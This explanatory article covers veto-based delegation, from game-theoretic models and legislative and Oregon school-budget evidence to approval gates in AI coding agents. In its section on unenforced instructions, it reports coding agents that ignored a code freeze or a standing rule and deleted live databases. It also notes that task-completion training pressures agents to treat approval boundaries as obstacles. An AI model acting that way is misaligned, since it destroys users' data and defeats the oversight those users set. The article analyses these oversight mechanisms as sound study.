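# Veto-based delegation and approval gates: when an agent proposes and the principal can only accept or reject

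## Proposal, veto and default: what the arrangement is

Veto-based delegation divides a decision between two parties. One proposes an action, and the other can accept or refuse it but cannot substitute another. Legislatures and company boards have long worked this way. Many people now work this way with AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or operating websites.

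When a programmer asks Claude Code, a coding agent, to fix a fault, the agent might change some files and then issue the command `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. In Manual mode, the software holds the command, shows it to the programmer and asks whether to proceed. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, documents four possible answers: a plain yes, a plain no, and two versions of yes that also change what happens to later commands. A plain yes runs the tests, while a plain no stops the agent's work without running them.

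### The parts

The agent is the party that proposes. The principal is the party for whom the agent acts, and who may approve or refuse. The default is what happens after a refusal, and political scientists usually call it the status quo. The default is harmless for the programmer, since nothing runs, but it can be much worse in other settings. For example, a legislature that refuses a budget may be left with last year's budget or with none. An approval gate is the point at which software holds an AI agent's action until someone answers.

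The arrangement is worth a theory partly because the agent usually knows something that the principal does not, and may want something different from what she would want if she knew it too. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov 2004) models this in the standard way. The action is a number p, and ω stands for the facts that only the agent knows, scaled so that ω is also the action the principal would choose if she knew them. Her payoff is −(p − ω)², so she loses more the further the action is from ω. The agent's payoff is −(p − (ω + b))², so the action it prefers is always higher than hers by b, its bias.

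For an AI agent, "wants" is shorthand for whatever its training has made it favour. For example, OpenAI says it optimises the main agent in Codex, its coding agent, to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. A single number b represents such a leaning only crudely, because the leaning may be strong in one task and absent in the next. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) studies a starker conflict, in which the agent's wishes do not depend on the facts at all, like those of a salesman who wants the sale whatever the customer needs.

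Theorists predict what the two sides will do by looking for an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies, with beliefs that fit them, such that neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. A made-up budget illustrates what this condition requires. A city department proposes its budget, and the council can only accept or refuse. If the council refuses, last year's budget of 50 million stays in force. The department knows how much is needed this year and always wants 10 million more. Suppose it proposes what it wants, and the council, aware of this, subtracts 10 million from every proposal to work out the need. If the need is 55 million, the department proposes 65 million. The council infers the need correctly and refuses, because 50 million is only 5 million too low while 65 million is 10 million too high. The department gets 15 million less than it wanted.

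If the department had proposed 72, the council would have inferred a need of 62, found 72 closer to that than 50, and accepted. The department would have ended up only 7 above the figure it wanted. It therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and once it does, the council's subtraction gives the wrong answer, so this pair of strategies is not an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, the council reads the proposals correctly, and the department has no reason to change them once it knows how the council reads them. The same game may have several equilibria, which Mylovanov counts as a drawback of veto-based delegation.

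### What the principal may do after a proposal

In many arrangements, an expert proposes an action and a principal responds. Mylovanov distinguishes these arrangements by which actions the principal may choose instead after seeing the proposal.

| Arrangement | What the principal may do after the proposal | Set of replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Take any action she likes | Every possible action |
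| Full delegation | Nothing; the agent's choice stands | Empty |
| Veto-based delegation | Approve, or fall back on the default | The default alone |

Under advice, the proposal is what game theorists call "cheap talk", a message that binds nobody and does not itself reduce the sender's payoff. Under full delegation, the principal has promised not to reverse the agent. A right to amend lies between advice and a veto because it lets the principal choose among several replacements for the proposal. The more replacements she has, the closer the arrangement comes to advice.

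When a committee brings a bill to the floor of a legislature under a closed rule, members may vote on it but not amend it. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) lists this alongside treaties that a legislature may accept or reject but not modify, budgets that a board puts to the voters, and bills that a president may sign or veto. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* notes that a company's board of directors can usually reject a proposal but cannot enact one of its own.

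The limit on the principal is sometimes legal but often practical. Mylovanov observes that the principal may lack the right to make a counter-proposal, but may equally lack the skill or the time. No rule prevents the programmer from typing a different command herself, but she is confined to yes or no because working out the alternative could take as much work as doing the job. The same prompt may therefore be a veto for a beginner and close to advice for an expert.

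Constrained delegation differs from all of these because the principal acts before the agent does. She fixes a set of permitted actions, and the agent chooses freely among them. This resembles a veto announced in advance, except that, in Mylovanov's account, the principal commits herself to ignoring what she learns from the agent's choice. Suppose the council had let the department spend anything up to 70 million. If the department chooses 65 million, that choice stands, even if the council can now work out that the need is 55 million and would rather have stayed at 50 million. With a veto, the council would learn from the proposal before deciding, and could then do what looked best.

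Coding agents combine constrained delegation with a veto. In Claude Code, a user can write rules that allow certain commands, deny others, and make the software ask about the rest. The allow and deny rules are constrained delegation, and the ask rules set up a veto. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar division in Codex between a sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically reach, and an approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. With the usual settings, Codex edits files in its working folder freely but needs approval to use the network.

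Of the two longer answers on the programmer's prompt, one approves the command and tells the software not to ask again about commands beginning with `npm test`. This replaces her veto over those commands with constrained delegation. The other switches the session to "auto mode", which keeps the approval gate but, as Anthropic explains, has a second model review actions instead of the user.

### Cases at the edge

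Claude Code can draw up a plan before it changes anything, and the user can edit that plan in a text editor before the agent proceeds. According to Anthropic, developers who build their own applications on the same software can offer "approve with changes", which lets the user alter a command before it runs. Because the user can amend the proposal in both cases, neither is veto-based delegation in the strict sense. How much this adds depends on whether the user knows enough to improve the plan or command.

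If the programmer answers no and attaches a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and carries on working, probably towards another proposal. Her refusal therefore does not lead to a fixed default, as it would without the comment, but she still cannot impose an action of her own through the prompt.

Claude Code can also ask the user multiple-choice questions with two to four options each. The definition of a veto covers such a menu as long as the principal can only pick an item or refuse them all. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) treats a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal as a menu with one item. Once the application adds an "Other" box where she can type any answer, the options are only advice, because she is no longer limited to choosing or refusing what the agent proposes.

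British ministers make a great deal of law through statutory instruments, which are detailed rules issued under powers granted by an Act of Parliament. With few exceptions, the two Houses can only accept or reject an instrument, not amend it, so this is veto-based delegation on a large scale. The UK Parliament's *The Legislative Process*, a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee, describes several procedures that differ in what happens if Parliament does nothing. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve a draft before the minister can make it law. Under the negative procedure, the instrument stands unless one House annuls it, usually within 40 days.

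There are also hybrids. A "made affirmative" instrument can take effect at once but lapses unless Parliament approves it, usually within 28 or 40 days; ministers used this route for coronavirus lockdown rules, as the Institute for Government records. A "draft negative" must wait before Parliament for a period before the minister can make it. Two separate features are at work, the meaning of silence and the timing of the action:

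| | The action waits | The action may come first |
|---|---|---|
| Silence blocks it | Affirmative | Made affirmative |
| Silence lets it through | Draft negative | Negative |

All four fit Mylovanov's definition, since the principal can only replace the proposal with the law as it would otherwise stand. They are far from equal in practice, because a veto that comes after the action is useful only to the extent that the action can be undone. In one Claude Code mode, which resembles the negative procedure, the agent edits files without asking and the user reviews the changes afterwards. This is reasonable for text files with a saved history, but useless for an email already sent.

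Both coding agents default to caution when an approver doesn't respond. In an application built on Claude Code, a permission request can stay pending indefinitely, and the action does not run in the meantime. In Codex, the action does not run if a machine approver's review times out.

When silence counts as approval, a veto's record is also hard to interpret. Parliament has rejected 16 statutory instruments out of more than 169,000 since 1950, and the Lords committee concluded that, with no real risk of defeat and no power to amend, it was doing little more than rubber-stamping. The UK Parliament's *Negative procedure* guide dates the last annulment by the House of Commons to 1979. The ratio probably makes rejection look rarer than it was, because for many years only around 1,200 of the 3,000 or more instruments made annually came under parliamentary scrutiny. Even a veto that is never used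 can shape every proposal, because, as Cameron and McCarty point out, a proposer who knows exactly what will pass never proposes anything that will fail. But under the negative procedure, the Commons debates an instrument only if a member asks and the government finds the time, so an instrument may also survive because hardly anyone looked at it.

*The agent is instructed to ask, but nothing enforces the instruction.* In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing in the live system was to change. The agent still wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a university lecture, attributes the failure partly to the fact that the freeze existed only as words, while the agent had real credentials for the live database.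 In a similar case in April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the agent's output afterwards, which cited a standing rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them.

Neither principal had a veto when it mattered, because no proposal reached them. In effect, both had delegated fully, and their instructions were only requests. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation between permission rules, which the software enforces, and instructions to the model, which affect only what it tries to do.

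Training an agent to ask for confirmation is an option in between. OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent to do this before actions with outside effects, such as purchases and emails. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked in 91% of the relevant test cases, which the company thought understated the true rate because of flaws in the test, and in 100% of those involving financial transactions. These are good rates, but unless software also holds the action until it is approved, the principal has a veto only when the agent stops to ask.

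*The principal approves a goal.* A teacher who says yes to "fix the grades and notify everyone" fully delegates the particular grades and emails to the agent, which works them out after she approves. The UT Austin lecture therefore ties approval to one exact action in one exact state of affairs, so if a single score changes after she agrees, the agent has to ask again.

### Where the idea comes from

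Veto arrangements were in use before there was a formal theory of them. During the Great Depression the US Congress began to hand powers to the executive while keeping a right, known as the legislative veto, to disapprove how the executive used them. The Supreme Court struck it down in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. Justice White dissented because he thought the ruling left Congress to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and giving its power away. Congress later developed expedited review procedures to similar effect. In political science, Romer and Rosenthal had published a formal model of the proposer's power in 1978. Economists studied the subject as a problem of hidden information. Crawford and Sobel analysed advice in 1982, Holmström developed a theory of delegation in 1984, and Dessein compared full delegation with both advice and a veto in 2002. AI agents brought the arrangement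 to ordinary users, who came to meet it many times a day, but people have already begun to review fewer of the agents' actions themselves. In recent versions of Claude Code, for example, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode unless the user or her organisation has chosen otherwise.

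## What the right to propose is worth when nothing is hidden

Even when the principal knows every relevant fact and each side knows exactly what the other wants, the agent has an advantage because he picks the one alternative that she can compare with the default. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out what that choice is worth when officials, such as a school superintendent or a highway department, ask local voters to approve a budget. Their model has many voters, and officials who want as much money as possible. They found that little changes if the officials want a large but limited budget instead. The logic is easiest to follow with a single principal.

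### One proposal on a line

The possible actions lie on a line, with the default at 0. The agent wants 1, and the principal wants v, which is between 0 and 1. Each judges an action only by its distance from the one it wants.

To solve the game, begin with her answer. If she refuses, she ends up at 0, a distance of v from her ideal. She will therefore accept any proposal a for which |a − v| ≤ v, which means every a from 0 to 2v. The agent knows this and proposes whichever acceptable action is closest to 1:

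outcome = the smaller of 1 and 2v

Suppose v = 0.3. The principal accepts anything from 0 to 0.6, so the agent proposes 0.6. She accepts but gains nothing, because 0.6 is as far above her ideal as the default is below it. How she breaks this tie hardly matters, since if she refused 0.6, the agent could propose 0.599, which she prefers to the default.

Once v reaches 0.5, the agent gets everything it wants. If v = 0.7, it proposes 1, and the principal ends up 0.3 from her ideal, when refusal would have left her 0.7 away. The agent would have chosen 1 even if it didn't need her approval, so she gains only because it happens to want something fairly close to what she wants.

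If the principal made the proposal and the agent could only accept or reject it, she would propose 0.3, and the agent would accept because 0.3 is closer to 1 than 0 is. Giving the agent the right to propose therefore moves the outcome from 0.3 to 0.6. Her veto keeps it from moving further, since under full delegation the agent would choose 1.

### Moving the default

The outcome in this model depends mostly on the default. If the default d is below the principal's ideal v, she accepts anything from d to 2v − d, which is as far above v as d is below it. In the table, v stays at 0.3 and only d changes.

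| Default | She accepts | Outcome | Her distance from 0.3 | Agent's distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.4 to 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.2 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

When the default falls from 0 to −0.2, refusing becomes worse for the principal, so the agent can raise its proposal from 0.6 to 0.8 and still have it accepted. In the last row, the default lies between the two ideals and stays in place, because the agent would only propose something higher and the principal would only accept something lower.

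A veto therefore protects the principal only against doing worse than the default. Most voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, a result Romer and Rosenthal call "seemingly perverse". If officials need approval for any tax at all, refusal means no service, and they can use that prospect to pass a very large budget. In the table, raising the default from 0 to 0.2 lowers the outcome from 0.6 to 0.4.

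Romer and Rosenthal describe a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more money voters will approve for the new one. Yet if a new bridge is worth building at all, its best size does not depend on how bad the old one was. They also warned against a proposal before the US Congress in 1976 to review federal programmes every five years from a base of zero, which supporters hoped would get rid of outdated programmes. Where most members wanted a programme to continue, a default of zero could help the agency that ran it get a bigger budget.

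### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon offered a way to test the model. School districts could raise a certain amount without a vote, but voters had to approve any budget above it. The amount was based on the district's spending in 1916, increased by 6% a year, so it varied widely between districts, and officials in the 1970s could not change it. In many districts it was zero.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 school districts that voted in 1971 on the budget for the coming school year. On average, officials first proposed spending $957 per student. If voters had refused, districts would have had a default budget averaging $258 per student in local money and $229 in state aid, about half as much in total. Ladha and colleagues estimated that schools could not stay open on less than about $211 per student, and some districts had closed their schools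 for several months after failing to pass a budget. Districts whose default was just below that level proposed 14.3% more than districts just above it, after allowing for family income, the tax cost to a household and the number of students per family.

However, the voters seem to have misjudged the default. They behaved as if state aid did not exist, in effect applying the $211 threshold to local money alone. If they had counted the aid, nearly every district would have been above the threshold, and the threat of closure would have had much less influence. The principal's answer depends on what she believes will happen if she refuses, so an agent can benefit from not correcting a mistaken belief.

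The results fit the model less well above the threshold. A higher default should lower the proposal, as it does in the table, but in the Oregon data a default 10% higher went with a proposal almost 2% higher. On these estimates, a district with a default of about $430 would have faced as large a proposal as one whose schools were about to close. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, argued that the effect could go either way if officials cannot predict who will turn out to vote. The Oregon votes are therefore good evidence that a disastrous default helps the agent, but they do not support the exact formula.

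*Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, a later study of Oregon votes between 1981 and 1986, also found that large districts used low defaults and the implied risk of closure to get more spending than voters wanted. The state then changed the default, so that from 1987 to 1990 a district that lost its vote could still spend at least as much as the year before. *The twilight of the setter?*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that this change sharply limited the officials' ability to win large budgets by threat. This is more direct evidence than a comparison between districts, which may differ in unmeasured ways, because the rule itself changed.

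### When the agent is less than certain, or may ask again

If officials had known exactly what voters would accept, every budget would have passed narrowly. The average yes vote on the first ballot was close to half, about 53.5%, but only 69 of the 111 districts passed their first proposal. Ladha and colleagues estimated that asking for $50 too much per student would cut the expected yes vote from 53.5% to 44.6%, so an official who aimed near the most voters would accept could easily ask for too much. Refusals happen when v is uncertain, and uncertainty also gives the principal a reason to refuse in the hope of a better offer.

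When v is known, the principal can't get a better offer by refusing. Cameron and McCarty describe a result by the political scientist David Primo, who let the agent propose again after every refusal and found that it makes the same proposal as before. Suppose there are two years, and the policy in force matters in each. If the principal with v = 0.3 refuses this year, the policy stays at 0 for now and she gets an offer of 0.6 next year. Both are 0.3 from her ideal. Accepting 0.6 at once leaves her equally far away in both years, so she gains nothing by waiting, and the agent has no reason to offer a policy closer to her ideal. The same reasoning works for any number of rounds, and Primo showed that it also holds when there is no last round.

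Oregon's voters gained little by rejecting budgets, even though officials were uncertain what voters would accept. Of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 proposed the same budget again, three asked for slightly more, and 23 asked for less. Only ten cut their proposal by more than 2%, and the average proposal fell from $985 to $973. All 42 eventually passed a budget, 25 of them on the second attempt. Ladha and colleagues suggest that more supporters may have voted, and some opponents may have changed sides, as closure approached.

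### When the principal can make a counter-offer

Letting the principal make a counter-offer changes the outcome far more than letting the agent make a second proposal. Suppose that, after refusing, the principal may make one final proposal, which the agent must accept or refuse. She proposes 0.3, and the agent accepts because the default is worse for it. Knowing this, she refuses anything other than 0.3 in the first round, so the agent gains nothing from the right to propose first.

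If a coin toss decides who makes the final proposal, the outcome is equally likely to be 0.3, the principal's ideal, or 0.6. Her average distance from her ideal would be 0.15, so she rejects anything above 0.45 in the first round. The even chance of proposing therefore wins back half of what the agent gained from being the only proposer.

McCarty (2000), in *Proposal rights, veto rights, and political bargaining*, asked more generally when each right is valuable. In his model, the members of a group bargain over a series of rounds about how to divide a sum of money. Each member has some chance of making the next proposal and some power to block others' proposals. Wikisum's *McCarty*, an anonymous student summary of the paper, gives the main findings. In a single take-it-or-leave-it round, it is always better to be the proposer. Over many rounds, a veto is worth more to patient members, because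 using it means waiting for another proposal. Proposal rights help a member only if the chance of proposing is high, and they help most when the others are impatient.

A veto is therefore likely to be worth more than a right to propose when its holder loses little by waiting and no player proposes very often. When one player makes nearly all the proposals, vetoes stop mattering in McCarty's model, whereas on the line the veto still held the agent to 0.6. The results probably differ because an agent on the line who was free to choose 1 would have left the principal much worse off than the default did. A player who gets no money if bargaining fails cannot do worse than the default, so protection against doing worse is worth nothing to that player.

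### Successive proposals to a group

Repeated proposals can be far more dangerous when the principal is a group. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent who makes proposals to voters over a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the majority chooses between the proposal and the current default. The winner becomes the default for the next round, and the winner of the last round takes effect. Voters anticipate later rounds. The agent can adapt each proposal to what has passed so far but cannot commit to future proposals in advance.

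Their example has four policies, three voters and three rounds. The default is z, which the agent likes least.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

One majority prefers y to z, a second majority prefers x to y, and a third majority prefers w to x. In the last round, the agent can therefore move the policy one step, from z to y, from y to x, or from x to w. By backward induction, each extra round lets it move the policy one step further.

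In the first round, the agent proposes y. If y passes, the two remaining rounds move the policy from y to w. If y fails, they move it from z, the starting policy, to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they vote for y, and the agent ends up with w, its favourite. All three voters prefer z to w, but voting no would not have kept z, because a different majority would have abandoned it in a later round.

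Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the agent gets its favourite policy from any starting point if and only if the group's preferences are "manipulable". This means that for every policy except the agent's favourite, there is another that both the agent and some majority strictly prefer. The condition fails when policies lie on a line, because no majority will agree to move towards the agent's ideal from a policy already between that ideal and the median voter's. But it almost always holds in the standard model when policies differ in three or more dimensions. It also holds when the agent can combine a policy with transfers of money, and three rounds are then enough under majority rule.

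The result depends on having a fixed last round. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, reworks the example without one. The agent then gets only y, as with a single proposal. Voters will not accept x because they expect the agent to then propose w.

None of this carries over to a single principal who knows what she wants. The model assumes more than one voter. Ali and colleagues extend it to other voting rules, but their general result for transfers covers only rules under which no voter has a veto. With one principal, the condition would require that for every current policy except the agent's favourite, there is another policy that she and the agent both prefer. This fails when the current policy is her own favourite, unless the agent shares it, because she would not prefer any other policy.

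Extra rounds do not help the agent against her either. If she prefers a second proposal to the first, and the first to the default, then she also prefers the second to the default, so the agent could have proposed it first. A majority's preferences need not be consistent in this way, as the example shows. A council that votes by majority on a single budget total is safe from this kind of manipulation, but it may be exposed when it votes on three or more budget lines together.

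## What a proposal reveals when the agent knows more

A voter who knows how much she wants the schools to spend can judge a proposed budget by how far it is from that figure. A patient has less to go on when judging a prescription, because the right treatment depends on how ill she is, and the doctor knows more about that than she does. Before deciding whether to accept it, she has to infer how ill she is from the prescription itself and some idea of what the doctor stands to gain from it.

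### Accepting as an inference

Economists usually study this problem with the model of bias and squared losses described earlier. The principal wants θ, a number that only the agent knows, and the agent wants θ + b. Before the agent proposes anything, the principal thinks θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. In the example that follows, b is 0.1 and the default is 0.4. In the city budget example, the need could then be anything up to 100 million, and the default would be 40 million instead of 50 million.

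Since the principal does not know θ, she has to compare the proposal with the default on average, over all the values of θ that might have led the agent to make it. With squared losses the comparison is simple. She should accept a proposal a above the default d if

E[θ | a] ≥ (a + d) / 2

where E[θ | a] is her estimate of θ after seeing a. In other words, her estimate must be at least as close to the proposal as to the default. For a proposal below the default, the inequality turns round.

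By this rule, she accepts a proposal of 0.6 if it leads her to expect a θ of 0.5 or more. Her expectation depends on the agent's bias. If the agent had no bias, 0.6 would mean that θ is 0.6, and she would accept. If the agent had a bias of 0.15 and always asked for exactly what it wanted, 0.6 would mean that θ is 0.45, and she would refuse.

### Why honest proposals fail near the default

If the principal subtracts the bias from each proposal, the agent may have a reason to exaggerate, as the city department had. If she can only accept or reject, the agent has no such reason when θ is far from the default. Suppose θ is 0.9 and the agent makes an honest proposal, one that asks for exactly what it wants, 1.0. The principal accepts because the proposal is 0.1 too high, while the default is 0.5 too low.

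The principal refuses honest proposals when θ is closer to the default. If θ is 0.45, she refuses an honest proposal of 0.55 because it is 0.1 away from what she wants, while the default is only 0.05 away. She would refuse every honest proposal between 0.4 and 0.6 for the same reason.

The agent does better by proposing 0.6, because the principal would infer that θ is 0.5, just high enough for her to accept. The agent benefits from this exaggeration whenever θ is between 0.4 and 0.5. But if the agent always proposes 0.6 in that range, the average θ given that proposal is about 0.45, and the principal should reject it.

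A proposal of 0.6 is believable only if the agent also makes it when θ is between 0.5 and 0.6, which brings the average back up to 0.5. In those cases the agent would prefer something between 0.6 and 0.7, so it will settle for 0.6 only if the principal would refuse the larger amount. A principal who refuses one proposal near the default must therefore refuse some larger ones too.

Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016), in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, work out how far this spreads. With these numbers, no equilibrium has a stretch of honest proposals anywhere between θ = 0.3 and θ = 0.7. This zone is four times as wide as the bias. If the bias were 0.2 and the default still 0.4, the zone would run from 0.2 to 1, so the agent's proposals could reveal θ exactly only in the lowest fifth of cases.

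### The most informative equilibrium

Inside the zone, the agent can still reveal roughly where θ lies by making the same proposal for every value in a range, which game theorists call pooling. The most informative equilibrium has three such ranges.

| θ | Agent proposes | Her estimate of θ | Estimate to proposal | Estimate to default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | θ + 0.1 | Exact | 0.1 | More than 0.1 |
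| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Above 0.7 | θ + 0.1 | Exact | 0.1 | More than 0.3 |

The last two columns show that the principal never gains by refusing. When the agent proposes 0.4, the principal's answer makes no difference, because 0.4 is also the default. At 0.6 she is indifferent, and at every other proposal she strictly prefers to accept.

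The agent's side needs checking where one range meets the next, since that is where it would be most tempted to switch.

- At θ = 0.3 it wants 0.4 and gets it.
- At θ = 0.4 it wants 0.5, which is equally far from 0.4 and 0.6.
- At θ = 0.6 it wants 0.7, equally far from 0.6 and 0.8.
- At θ = 0.7 it wants 0.8 and gets it.

Between these points, the agent always proposes the acceptable option closest to its ideal. If θ is 0.5, for example, its ideal is 0.6, and it proposes that.

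The equilibrium holds only if the principal would refuse proposals that the agent never makes in it, such as 0.5 or 0.7. She has no past experience from which to judge what such a proposal means. She would refuse 0.5 if it led her to expect a θ below 0.45, and 0.7 if it led her to expect a θ below 0.55. She can hold both beliefs and still think that a bigger request signals a bigger need, because she estimates θ at 0.35 after a proposal of 0.4, at 0.5 after 0.6, and at 0.65 after 0.8.

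The principal's average loss in any equilibrium is the square of the average excess (how far outcomes lie above θ on average) plus the variance of the excess, which measures how loosely outcomes follow θ. Here the average excess is 0.1, the same as the bias, which adds 0.01 to her loss. The variance adds about 0.0013 to both her loss and the agent's, so both would prefer proposals that reveal more if the average excess stayed the same.

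### A veto that she never uses

In this equilibrium the principal accepts every proposal, but her veto still changes what the agent proposes in four cases out of ten, by deterring proposals she would reject. If θ is 0.35, the agent would like 0.45 but proposes the default, because the principal would reject 0.45. If θ is 0.55, it would like 0.65 but settles for 0.6. An observer who saw only the 100% approval rate might conclude that the veto had no effect.

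The threat of a veto doesn't always help the principal. When θ is 0.45, the agent would choose 0.55 if it could decide alone. Because she would reject 0.55, it proposes 0.6 instead, and she ends up further from what she wants than if she had no veto.

A principal who signed everything without reading it would also have an approval rate of 100%. If the agent knew this, it would propose θ + 0.1 every time, and over many decisions its proposals would spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.1. A principal who is ready to refuse gets proposals clustered at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with none in between. The approval rate alone cannot distinguish these two principals, but the agent's proposals could, especially the values it never proposes.

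The approval rate also depends partly on choices that don't affect the outcome. When θ is between 0.3 and 0.4, the default is the best outcome the agent can get. It can propose the default, 0.4, or it can propose 0.45, knowing the principal will refuse. Both lead to the default, but the approval rate is 100% if the agent always does the first and 90% if it always does the second.

### Which equilibrium to expect

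The same bias and default also support other equilibria. The best known comes from Gilligan and Krehbiel's *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (1987). A majority of the US House of Representatives can choose the House's procedures, yet it often gives up the right to amend its committees' bills. Gilligan and Krehbiel argued that it does so because a committee has more reason to study a subject, and can pass on more of what it learns, if the House cannot rewrite its proposals.

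In their equilibrium, with the numbers used here, the agent gets its ideal when θ is below 0.3 or above 0.7, as before. The outcome is 0.4 when θ is between 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.8 when it is between 0.5 and 0.7. This equilibrium has one compromise proposal, 0.8, instead of two. At θ = 0.5 the agent wants 0.6, which is equally far from 0.4 and 0.8, so it is indifferent between them. The principal estimates θ at 0.6 when she sees 0.8, so she is indifferent too.

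This equilibrium is simpler but cruder. The average excess is still 0.1, but its variance is 0.0053, exactly four times as large as in the equilibrium with three pooled ranges. The approval rate also differs, even though the only change is in what the principal and the agent expect of each other. When θ is between 0.3 and 0.5, Gilligan and Krehbiel have the agent make various proposals between 0.4 and 0.8, and the principal rejects them all, so she turns down one proposal in five.

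Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, found the more informative equilibrium. They showed that when a single committee holds the information, some of it is always lost, but less is lost if the legislature cannot amend the bill. They could not show that their equilibrium was the best possible under a veto. For more than a decade, economists comparing a veto with other arrangements had to choose among the known equilibria without knowing what others existed, and their choice could change the result.

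Lubensky and Schmidbauer closed this gap by describing every equilibrium. They divide the range of θ into intervals, in each of which the agent either proposes its ideal or pools. One can build any equilibrium by starting from the interval that contains the default and adding one interval at a time, provided that the principal would accept each pooled proposal and the agent is indifferent wherever the outcome jumps. Under a veto, there may be a continuum of choices at every step, so there are far more equilibria than when the agent gives only advice, where the first boundary fixes all the rest. They also proved that Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium is the most informative when the default is neither very low nor very high, which for a bias of 0.1 means between 0.1 and 0.7. The published version, *Equilibrium informativeness in veto games* (2018), retains this result.

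The proof does not show which equilibrium real people would reach. Both sides are better off by 0.004 in Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium than in Gilligan and Krehbiel's, so two parties who could discuss it beforehand would have reason to agree on Krishna and Morgan's. But they would have to settle on two compromise proposals instead of one, with no outside guide to where these should be.

Lubensky and Schmidbauer describe an equilibrium that reveals less than the most informative one but is better for the principal. The two are identical up to θ = 0.8, after which the agent in the less informative one always proposes 0.9. This stops the agent from overshooting when θ is high and lowers the principal's average loss from 0.0113 to 0.01. However, she would have to refuse anything above 0.9. To refuse 0.95, she would need to expect θ to be below 0.675, even though a proposal of 0.9 makes her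 expect 0.9. It is hard to see why a slightly larger request should lower her estimate so much, and an agent might reasonably doubt that she would refuse.

### A test with students

*The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017) tested some of these ideas at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The main experiment had 320 participants, 120 of whom played a game with a veto. In each of 30 rounds, a computer drew a number between 0 and 100. A proposer saw the number and wanted an outcome 10 points above it, or 20 points above it in other sessions. A decision-maker who had not seen the number wanted the outcome to match it, but could only accept the proposal or reject it, which set the outcome at 50.

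A third player also saw the number, wanted an outcome as far below it as the proposer's preferred outcome was above it, and could send the decision-maker a message. Battaglini and colleagues did not run a veto game with only one informed player, so their results apply only indirectly to the worked example. Gilligan and Krehbiel, in later work, and Krishna and Morgan had also analysed the three-player game, and had disagreed about it. The proposer usually asks for what he himself wants in Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, but often asks for what the decision-maker wants in Krishna and Morgan's.

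The students behaved much more like the former. Proposers asked for their own ideal, to within half a point, 70% of the time with a bias of 10 and 53% of the time with a bias of 20. They asked for the decision-maker's ideal in only about 3% of rounds at either level.

Decision-makers accepted nearly every proposal below 50. They rejected more than half of those between 50 and 70 when the bias was 10, and more than half of those between 50 and 90 when it was 20. They accepted most proposals above those ranges. This is close to the best response to a proposer who honestly asks for what they want. If a proposer with a bias of 10 asks for 65, the true number is 55, so rejecting the proposal is better because the resulting 50 is closer to 55 than 65 is.

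| | Bias 10 | Bias 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome was the default | 21% | 44% |
| Outcome was the proposer's ideal | 60.5% | 37% |
| Outcome was the decision-maker's ideal | 3% | 2% |
| Variance of outcome minus true number | 87 | 326 |

Doubling the bias nearly quadrupled the variance, so the decision-makers' choices followed the facts much less closely. At both levels of bias, outcomes averaged between 6 and 7 points higher than the decision-makers wanted.

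These decision-makers used their veto often, unlike the principal in the most informative equilibrium. Many proposers kept asking for their ideal in the range where refusal was likely, and did worse as a result. Some learned to compromise when the number was moderately above the default, as Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium for this game predicts.

The third player may also have made refusals more common. Decision-makers ended up with 50 more often than either equilibrium predicts. Battaglini and colleagues suggest that people who hear two conflicting accounts tend to ignore both, and 50 was the natural choice for someone who had learned nothing. A principal who hears from a single agent would not get conflicting accounts. Battaglini and colleagues found the same general pattern in further sessions with another 233 participants, some of whom kept the same partners throughout.

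### Too much treatment and the wrong treatment

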